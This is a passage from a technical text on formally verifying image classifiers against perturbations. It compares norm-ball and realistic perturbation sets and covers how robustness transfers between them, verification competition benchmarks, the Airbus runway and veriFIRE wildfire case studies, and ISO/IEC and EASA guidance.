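The evidence that the label is correct comes from the test set, where 959 images of 1s and none of the 8,865 images of other digits followed the proved pattern for 1. By the sampling bound used earlier for random noise, fewer than about 0.3% of images that follow the pattern should be other digits, with 95% confidence. That estimate holds only for images from the same source as the test set, and an attacker could search for an altered 7 that follows the pattern. The check also gives no assurance about the 16% of handwritten 1s that don't follow the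 pattern, which include every 1 that the network misreads.

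## What random and realistic perturbation sets each miss

Most perturbation sets restrict either the size of a change or its form, and each kind leaves out errors that the other would include. Unstructured sets, such as norm balls and few-pixel sets, limit the size of a change but allow any pattern, including random noise. Realistic sets, such as a range of rotations, allow only changes of a named form, but those changes can alter many pixels by a large amount.

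### Changes inside and outside each set

The example is again the white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, in a black 28 × 28 image. The table compares four changes to it with five possible perturbation sets, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Change | L∞ ball, radius 0.1 | L2 ball, radius 1.4 | Up to six pixels | Brightness, up to ±0.2 | Shifts of up to two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
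| Every pixel up or down by 0.02 at random | in | in | out | out | out |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | in | out | out | in | out |
| One black pixel turned white | out | in | in | out | out |
| Stroke moved sideways by one pixel | out | out | out | out | in |

The user only has to choose a radius to define the L∞ ball, and needs no knowledge of cameras or weather. The ball includes the faint speckle, although nobody described it, as well as small compression errors and faint patterns that an attacker designs. But it excludes a one-pixel shift, which can happen whenever a camera moves slightly.

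A larger ball doesn't solve this, because any L∞ or L2 ball that includes the moved stroke also includes an image with no stroke. The moved stroke is at L∞ distance 1 and L2 distance 6.3, as calculated earlier. An L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every image, and the all-black image is at L2 distance 4.5.

The set of shifts includes the moved stroke and very few other images. However, it excludes images with even the faintest speckle, so a proof for the shifts does not cover a shifted picture from a slightly noisy camera.

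Norm-ball proofs can overlook changes that do happen, as *Beyond ℓp*, an online guide to verification, concludes. The guide also concludes that these proofs can rule out errors from changes that never happen, but this understates their value. Every camera adds some faint noise, and an attacker who can edit the digital image can choose any pattern.

### When a proof for one set covers another

A proof for one set is guaranteed to hold for another only if the first set contains the second, because the classifier may give any label to an image outside the proved set.

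For norm balls, the test is simple. In an image with d pixels, every change satisfies

L∞ distance ≤ L2 distance ≤ √d × L∞ distance.

The first inequality is why a proof at L∞ radius 0.1 covers L2 radius 0.1, as explained earlier. The second converts from L2 to L∞. For 784 pixels, √d is 28, so a proof at L2 radius 1.4 covers L∞ radius 0.05 (1.4 / 28). These conversions lose a lot of coverage. Converting an L∞ radius of 0.1 to L2 and back leaves an L∞ radius of 0.0036, which is less than one grey level.

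Often neither the L2 ball nor the L∞ ball contains the other. According to Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, this happens when the L2 radius lies between the L∞ radius and √d times the L∞ radius. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, this holds for every L2 radius between 0.1 and 2.8, including the 1.4 in the table. At those table radii, only the L2 proof covers turning one black pixel white, and only the L∞ proof covers brightening by 0.1. The usual radii for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, also meet the condition.

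A proof for a realistic perturbation set also covers only the changes in that set. A proof for rotations of up to ten degrees covers rotations of up to five, but not shifts. Even changes of similar size and type may need separate proofs. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a Trojan trigger, a fixed pattern that an attacker adds to part of an image. A proof against one trigger does not extend to another, even at a similar scale.

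### Whether robustness carries over without inclusion

A classifier might withstand changes that its proof doesn't cover. Experiments in 2018 and 2019 examined this by training networks on one type of change and testing them on others. These experiments used random noise or attacks, so high scores don't guarantee robustness.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to classify photographs into 16 everyday classes, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Each network was trained on one type of distortion and beat human observers on that type. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and vice versa. The two types of noise look much alike to people, although Geirhos and colleagues based this on an informal comparison.

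Training on more types of distortion did not help. Two further networks trained on every distortion in the experiment except one of the two noises, and did well on all the types they had seen. On the omitted noise they reached only 11% to 14% accuracy, whereas a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. The images with uniform noise were also greyscale and had reduced contrast, but the network not trained on uniform noise had already seen both changes, so they probably don't explain its failure. The noise was heavy, however, so the result doesn't show whether robustness to very faint noise carries over.

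In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested a published network by Aleksander Madry and co-authors, trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They compared it with an ordinary network and two versions of their own classifier, ABS, which learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. One version, Binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly after the strongest of many attacks on each image.

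| Network | Unaltered | L∞, up to 0.3 | L2, up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Trained for L∞ | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

Training against L∞ perturbations made the network somewhat more robust to L2 perturbations, but less robust than the ordinary network to changes in a few pixels. Changing four pixels in a typical digit was enough to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The scores for the ABS versions are less certain, because their design makes them harder to attack and a better attack might lower the scores.

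The few-pixel test also shows that sampled noise is a poor substitute for a search. When Schott and colleagues added random salt-and-pepper noise to at most 12 pixels, the L∞-trained network classified 56% of the digits correctly. Their search started from such noise and restored every pixel not needed for the error, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a similar network and found a likely reason for the weakness. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which is also how Ford and colleagues explained such a network's poor results in noise. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the threshold defends against raising them by up to 0.3, but not against turning them white.

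The gap between robustness to L∞ changes and robustness to rotations and shifts was even larger. On CIFAR-10, their network trained for L∞ changes of 4/255 withstood such changes on 71% of the images. When the attacker could instead rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, the network withstood the attack on about 9%, compared with 6% for an ordinary network. A network trained on those rotations and shifts withstood the L∞ changes on none of the images.

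Tramèr and Boneh also prove that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their artificial dataset, each image has one strong pixel that usually matches the label, and many weak pixels that each lean slightly towards it. Faint noise can't fool a classifier that relies on the strong pixel, but changing that pixel alone can. If the classifier adds up the weak pixels instead, one changed pixel hardly matters, but a faint change to all of them reverses the total. For suitable L∞ and L1 radii, no classifier can have an average error rate below 50% across the two types of change. Rotating or shifting the image causes a similar conflict because it moves the strong pixel to an unknown position. Tramèr and Boneh say that their dataset is much simpler than real ones, so the theorem explains how a conflict can arise but not how severe it is for photographs.

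### Newer results on transfer

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, later measured transfer with proofs instead of attacks. They tried to verify networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for changes that their training had not included. At L∞ radius 2/255, a network trained on rotations of up to ten degrees was provably robust on 1.6% of the images. Two networks trained on smaller geometric changes, one of which was also trained on contrast and brightness changes, reached 32% and 33%. A network trained for L∞ robustness reached 60%.

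Some robustness did carry over from L∞ and L2 training to rotation and shear. For rotations of up to two degrees combined with a 2% shear, the proofs covered 33% of images for a network trained for L∞ and 41% for one trained for both L∞ and L2.

A low proof rate in such tests may reflect a failure of the verifier rather than of the network. For the network trained only for L2, the verifier found no proofs under the same small rotation and shear, but it found proofs for 37% of the images under rotations of up to ten degrees. A 2% shear is unlikely to fool the network on every image, so the verifier's bounds were probably too loose.

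The problem still appears in recent results. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained for a single L∞ or similar noise budget do substantially worse when tested with another, so even the training radius matters. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) compares attacks with simpler disturbances on networks that detect changes between satellite images. It warns that the comparison does not establish robustness to natural corruption, and that any claim of robustness depends on the test's design.

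### Verifying the union of several sets

Since transfer is unreliable, users can verify the classifier on several sets and require it to pass them all. Proving robustness on each set also proves it on their union, so users can run a suitable verifier on each set in turn. The main difficulty is obtaining a classifier that passes. *Beyond ℓp* describes robustness to several threats as being at a very early stage.

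The failure rates for two separate sets don't determine the failure rate for their union. If 10% of images fail for each set, between 10% and 20% fail for the union, depending on how many fail for both. Tramèr and Boneh found that most images withstood either every type of change they tested or none. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, found less overlap. Combining types of image change, including blur, lower resolution and noise, raised the failure rate of all five models tested, even after checks that the correct label still applied.

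To train for a union, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image with every type of change and trained on the most damaging result. On CIFAR-10, their network withstood both L∞ changes and rotations with shifts on 65.7% of the images, compared with 8.7% for the network trained for L∞ alone. On MNIST, their network trained for L∞, L1 and L2 together withstood all three on only about 50% of the images. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, raised this to 58.4% by choosing the most damaging distance at every step of the attack, rather than only at the end.

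Jiang and colleagues obtained proofs for a union. On CIFAR-10, they used an L∞ radius of 8/255, an L2 radius of 0.5 and an L1 radius of 1, with these results in percent:

| Network trained for | Correct, unaltered | Proved, L∞ | Proved, L2 | Proved, L1 | Proved, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| L∞ and L2 | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |

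Someone who verified only the L∞ ball would prefer the first network to the third, although the first is provably robust for all three balls on only 3.5% of the images. Verifying the union of the balls reveals this difference, which matters less at small radii. With an L∞ radius of 2/255, an L2 radius of 0.25 and an L1 radius of 0.5, the L∞-trained network passed all three tests on 60.3% of the images, and joint training raised this only to 61.2%.

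Training the third network for broader robustness lowered its accuracy. It classifies only 49.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, 29 percentage points less than the network trained for L2. Joint training also takes longer. On MNIST, one pass through the data took 153 seconds, compared with 89 for L∞ alone. Tramèr and Boneh note that the computation their method requires grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types, and the verifier likewise needs a separate run for each set.

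### What the union leaves out

Even the union of two norm balls can leave gaps. If a verifier has proved an MNIST digit robust at L∞ radius 0.1 and at L1 radius 2.8, neither proof covers a copy with one pixel changed by 0.101 and each of the other 783 by 0.0035. The largest change exceeds the L∞ radius and the total change of 2.84 exceeds the L1 radius, although the copy's L2 distance from the original is only 0.14. By Croce and Hein's formula, the largest L2 ball inside this union has a radius of just under 0.14.

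For a linear classifier, the two proofs cover more than the union of the two balls. The boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every weighted average of their images does too. These averages include an L2 ball of radius 0.53. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so Croce and Hein can use this argument only within the linear piece around the image.

Their follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), applies this to CIFAR-10, with an L1 radius of 12 and an L∞ radius of 8/255. The weighted averages of points in these two balls contain an L2 ball of radius 0.62, but the union of the two balls contains one of only 0.22. In the paper, they consider it at least plausible that a ReLU network trained for the two outer balls will also withstand L2 changes of 0.5. That is a reasonable basis for training, but a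 user who needs a guarantee at L2 radius 0.5 still has to verify that ball.

Leaving out combinations of noise and movement has a larger effect. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker divide a budget between the two, for example by using half the permitted rotation and shift with half the permitted L∞ noise. The table gives the percentage of images on which networks trained for the union of the two sets withstood each attack.

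| Dataset and types of change | One type at a time | Divided between types |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ with rotation and shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with rotation and shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing L∞ and L1 changes made little difference, as expected from the argument about flat boundaries when a network is nearly linear around the image. That argument does not apply to rotation, and on MNIST the mixed attack fooled the network on another 21% of the digits.

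A user can close this gap by verifying a combined set, as VeriDou does for blur and pixel noise. For rotation and noise, the image would first rotate by any permitted angle and then receive any permitted noise. Either change may be zero, so the combined set contains every image from the two separate sets as well as every mixture. But it also allows the full rotation and the full noise at once, which may make some pictures unreadable. Smaller ranges reduce that risk but cover less of each separate change.

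Both a union and a combined set may miss a change that nobody listed. Users can estimate how much this matters by leaving one type of change out of training and verification, then testing the classifier on it, much as Geirhos and colleagues did with noise. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built an ImageNet test on this principle, using attacks that were not part of the networks' training, four of them new. The defences of the time provided little robustness to these attacks.

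## How the sets are chosen in competitions, industry and standards

Benchmark designers choose perturbation sets that help them compare verifiers. A manufacturer cares more about the images its cameras will record, but it can use only the sets its verifier can handle.

### Image benchmarks in the 2026 competition

Research groups propose benchmarks for the verification competition, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Every claim has a time limit, and the rules cap the total for each benchmark at six hours. This favours small collections of claims that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

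The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark with two small vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. Both transformers classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The perturbation set is the L∞ ball of radius 1/255, so each colour value may change by at most one level. The team removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, as well as images whose robustness a simple method could already prove, then picked 100 of the rest at random for each network.

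ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, α,β-CROWN for 123 and a tool called Vibecheck for 111. Up to 77 of ACT's proofs were not confirmed by another tool. No tool found a counterexample. After the filtering, a program that answered "proved" without checking anything might also have earned full marks, and the proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. On the distribution-shift benchmark, where eight claims are false, ACT gave a wrong or unsupported answer on seven of them. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed a benchmark for catching such mistakes, with counterexamples hidden where common attacks are unlikely to find them. On that benchmark, NeuralSAT lost points on eight of the 60 claims and α,β-CROWN on one.

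The traffic-sign benchmark uses three networks that restrict weights or activations to −1 and +1 to save memory and energy. Its proposers, from the West University of Timisoara, picked three random test images for each network and five L∞ radii: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which only make sense if pixel values run from 0 to 255. This gives 45 claims, with eight minutes allowed for each. Trying five radii on each of the nine images amounts to a rough search for its critical ε.

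The proposers say that signs are hard to read from a car because perspective, shade and lighting change, colours fade, and some signs are partly hidden. The L∞ balls contain only very slight versions of these effects. Even so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 claims, and no tool proved any of them.

MetaRoom is closer to a physical change. Its small networks recognise objects in a room from a robot's camera, and its images come from a dense three-dimensional scan, from which the view at any camera position can be computed. The camera moves along one axis or turns about another, but only by tiny amounts, such as 10^-5 metres or 2.5 × 10^-4 degrees. Covering one centimetre of movement in either direction would take 1,000 such ranges. If the camera's view is about 60 degrees wide, each of the 56 pixel columns spans about one degree, so the turn shifts the picture by roughly 1/4,000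 of a pixel.

For the competition, the proposers simplified the set further by letting each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement. As with the rotated stroke, this box contains images that no camera movement produces. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 claims and found counterexamples to six. The proofs also hold for the camera movements inside the box, but the counterexamples may be false alarms.

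The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on these benchmarks and three others, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | How the proposers picked the claims | Claims | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Random images, without those an attack breaks or a simple method proves | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Three random images per network, five radii | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
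| MetaRoom | Tiny camera movements around correctly classified views | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random images, without those a simple method proves | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | The same | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained for robustness | By how long α,β-CROWN needs | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The 2026 competition also began requiring counterexamples to lie exactly inside the perturbation set. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside it, to allow for rounding. This in effect enlarged the set, so one tool could earn points for proving a claim and another for refuting it. A tool still gets its points for a counterexample if the network's output misses the required condition by at most 10^-4, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to penalise a competing proof.

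### Why the solved share describes verifiers

A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Over the 24 benchmarks in the main track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, although its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, scored 1,813.6.

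On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points without proving robustness in any case. It showed that the networks change their answers in at least 36 of 45 cases, so its high score reflects its success at finding the classifiers' failures.

The share of claims solved also depends on which images the proposers keep. For the last benchmark in the table, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University first ran α,β-CROWN on the whole test set for each of six networks. This produced the 60,000 claims mentioned at the beginning, and the tool settled 95% of them within its limit of 1,000 seconds. For each network he then chose two claims that had taken up to ten seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer and three that had timed out. On these 60 claims, with the same networks and radii but an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 63%.

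Assessing these classifiers requires results for the whole test set. For example, one of the networks is correct and provably robust on 66.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, starts with an existing network and builds a second one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. The two classifiers are therefore equally safe, but a tool may prove or disprove fewer claims about the second.

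None of this is a fault in a contest between verifiers. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between competitors. It settled 149 of 150 claims in a malware classification benchmark. By his reasoning, such a benchmark is little use for measuring further progress in verification, even if the classifier matters a great deal to its users.

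### The Airbus runway classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified a prototype that could help pilots watch for objects on the ground while taxiing. Airbus had collected video on 400 flights over two years. The network takes greyscale crops reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and classifies them as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the study covers only those 1,145. Airbus does not intend to use this version in its products.

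The study considers noise, brightness and contrast because of their sources. Sensors, their electronics and poor light add noise. Weather, time of day and scenery change the brightness and contrast, and Elboher and colleagues consider these conditions too varied to predict. Engineers can reduce sensor noise by filtering the image and monitoring the camera.

Noise is the L∞ ball of radius ε, and brightness adds one number b, between −β and β, to all pixels. Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a mean value μ by a factor c:

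x′ = μ + c(x − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Here μ is fixed at 0.2585. An extra layer computes the brightness or contrast change, much as described earlier for parametrised transformations.

The verifier, Marabou, limited which combinations the study could include. Brightness and noise combine easily because both are additions. Contrast multiplies x by a factor c, so if noise also varied x, the verifier would have to handle a product of two unknowns. The study therefore covers brightness with noise but not contrast with noise, although a dim, hazy picture from a real camera may have both a contrast change and noise.

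### Saving queries by monotonicity

Elboher and colleagues tested five noise levels (including zero) together with six brightness levels, or 30 combinations per image. Many of the answers follow from others, because widening either range can only add images to the set. Their algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Start with the widest noise range and the narrowest brightness range.
2. If the verifier proves the claim, mark all narrower noise ranges at this brightness level as proved, and move to the next wider brightness range.
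3. If it finds a counterexample, mark all wider brightness ranges at this noise level as failed, and move to the next narrower noise range.

If noise of 0.2 fools the network without any brightness change, that one answer shows that all six combinations with noise of 0.2 fail. The algorithm moves along the boundary between proved and failed combinations, so it needs at most ten calls to the verifier if every call gives an answer. In practice it averaged about 12, probably because a call that times out doesn't settle any other combination.

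The method still saved 59% of the queries. An ordinary binary search over nine levels saved 62% for contrast, which has only one parameter. These savings matter because a single query could run for more than six hours, and 48 of the 1,145 images exceeded the total limit of 80 hours for noise and brightness.

### What the Airbus results support

The table shows some of the results.

| Change | Images | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
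|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.3 with noise up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 100 | 484 | 513 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

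Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, and find this somewhat reassuring because lighting is so unpredictable. Part of the difference would appear with any classifier, because changing the brightness by up to 0.1, or the contrast with γ = 0.1, produces images inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.1. At equal settings, a classifier can therefore never be less robust to brightness or contrast than to noise. The study's contribution is to show how large the difference is for this network, which withstood brightness changes of 0.5 on 87% of the images but provably withstood noise of 0.05, a tenth of that, on only 21%.

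The word "noise" is also misleading here, because random sensor noise almost never matches the worst pattern in an L∞ ball, as the linear classifier with 784 pixels showed. The 829 counterexamples at 0.1 show that an attacker who controls the pixels could fool the network, but not that the camera's own noise would. Sampling realistic noise would test that better.

The brightness formula has a different problem, because it doesn't clip pixel values at black and white. If b is 0.5, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1.3, while a camera would record 1. At large settings, the proofs therefore cover pictures no camera can store and leave out overexposed ones, in which several bright shades merge into white. The brightness layer described earlier avoids this by clipping.

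### A manufacturer's blur model in the veriFIRE detector

Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, has an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared video. One network proposes suspicious spots. A second receives a 25 × 25 crop around each spot from two consecutive frames and computes a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified the second network in *veriFIRE*. They planted simulated fires in real background recordings, only in the second frame.

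A new fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel. The sensor records mostly its own blur, which spreads the fire's energy over 5 × 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplies a function that computes the 25 pixel values from three numbers: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, and a blur parameter σ. Refaeli and colleagues multiply the result by a fourth number, the fire's intensity I.

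Each range has a physical meaning. The position varies by up to half a pixel in each direction, the range for σ covers manufacturing differences, and I runs from a minimum intensity to an upper limit set by the sensor. The ranges for σ and I are confidential.

The manufacturer's function is a nonlinear simulation that verifiers can't read, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network, B, to imitate it:

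1. They sampled many combinations of the four numbers and computed the correct 5 × 5 patch for each with the manufacturer's function.
2. They trained B, which has 18,521 parameters, to predict the patch from the four numbers.
3. They added a fixed layer that inserts the patch into the middle of a background crop.
4. They connected this layer to the detector and asked α,β-CROWN to prove that the score stays at or above τ throughout the four ranges.

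The verifier thus analyses one network with four inputs, as in the earlier work with learned generators. Unlike those generators, B approximates a known formula, so its output can be compared with the correct answer at any point.

α,β-CROWN had up to four hours for each of 2,011 background crops. It proved the claim for 548 (27%), found counterexamples for 212 (11%) and ran out of time on 1,251 (62%). (The description of the experiment gives 1,698 crops, but the results add up to 2,011.) Proofs took more than two hours on average, and counterexamples took 44 seconds. Four parameters were enough to make most claims too hard to settle within the time limit, even for a detector with only 92,481 parameters.

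A second property, with a single parameter, requires that the score not fall below its original value when a fire becomes up to twice as intense. The verifier settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each, proving 1,134 (56%) and refuting 877 (44%). A refuted case need not be a missed fire, because the score may drop slightly and still exceed τ. In a proved case, the score may rise and then partly fall as intensity increases, as long as it stays at or above its starting value.

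### What the imitation leaves open

The blur proofs cover the patches that B produces, not those of the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues treat B's training and validation errors as negligible because they were below the sensor's noise floor. These measurements are good evidence about B's typical error, but they were taken only at sampled points, and B could be less accurate between those points. Refaeli and colleagues list verifying B as future work.

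Even an error below the noise floor might matter, because the detector may not tolerate changes of that size and the proofs don't cover them. If someone proved that no pixel of B's patch is ever off by more than δ, the verifier could let each of the 25 pixels vary by a further δ. A proof for this wider set would also cover the manufacturer's patches, though it would probably take even longer. Counterexamples are easier to check, since an engineer can put the same four numbers into the manufacturer's function and run the detector on the result.

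Refaeli and colleagues used random testing to choose a minimum fire intensity that the detector already classified satisfactorily. The set therefore excludes fainter fires that the detector misses, much as activation patterns can exclude a network's own errors. The 212 counterexamples show that the set still includes some failures, and Elbit's engineers use them to find difficult backgrounds and retrain the network. The proofs can't show whether the minimum intensity is low enough for firefighters.

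### What the ISO/IEC standard requires

The main international standard on the subject is Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which covers formal methods such as verification. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists this edition as current.

The standard treats robustness as inseparable from the domain in which a network operates. It defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. For a face-recognition camera, the attributes might be that a face measures at least 40 × 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible.

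In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A domain "shall" be determined by clearly defined attributes, and the robustness specification "should" bound them. The 2022 draft only described clear attributes as necessary for a domain to be of practical use. The developer uses the attributes to generate new inputs from an existing one, so they play the same role as the parameters of a transformation. In one of the standard's examples, a car must keep its label under every rotation of up to five degrees.

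The four blur parameters in veriFIRE fit this description well. A plain norm ball can also fit it, because the standard mentions pixel intensity as a possible attribute and a radius bounds that intensity. Another passage provides the link to operating conditions, allowing developers to verify robustness to changes in the environment through "relevant proxy specifications" within the domain of use. The clauses on robustness and domains don't give a radius, a list of transformations or a test of relevance. A developer who follows them has to state the set clearly, but could still pick ε = 1/255 because other people use it.

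The standard also notes that a local proof applies only to the image it starts from. Global claims are easier to state when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance systems, than when the inputs are pixels. ISO/IEC has drafted a Part 3 on statistical methods, intended to complement the formal ones in cases that proof cannot cover.

### Aviation guidance and the ForMuLA report

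The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on approving neural networks for aircraft. According to Elboher and colleagues, the agency expects verification to become one way of showing compliance, both during training and when engineers build the network into a system. It also considers current methods limited in the size of network they can handle and the properties they can express, and in its AI roadmap it calls for more general guarantees of stability. Elboher and colleagues justify their choice of noise, brightness and contrast with their own argument about cameras and weather, and they cite no EASA rule for the ranges they test.

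In April 2023, EASA and the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Collins cites the report in its description of a benchmark it contributed to the verification competition. In that description, Collins presents checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. The benchmark's networks use sensor readings, not images, to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last.

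The benchmark has three kinds of claim. In robustness claims, two to 16 readings change by 5% to 40% around a randomly chosen test case. In monotonicity claims, readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%. The third kind requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given limits, so an engineer can write it without starting from a test case. Seven tools settled all 62 claims, proving 45 and refuting 17.

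Engineers can judge such limits because each reading is a physical quantity. But even here, the benchmark's description doesn't derive the 5% to 40% from the accuracy of particular sensors.
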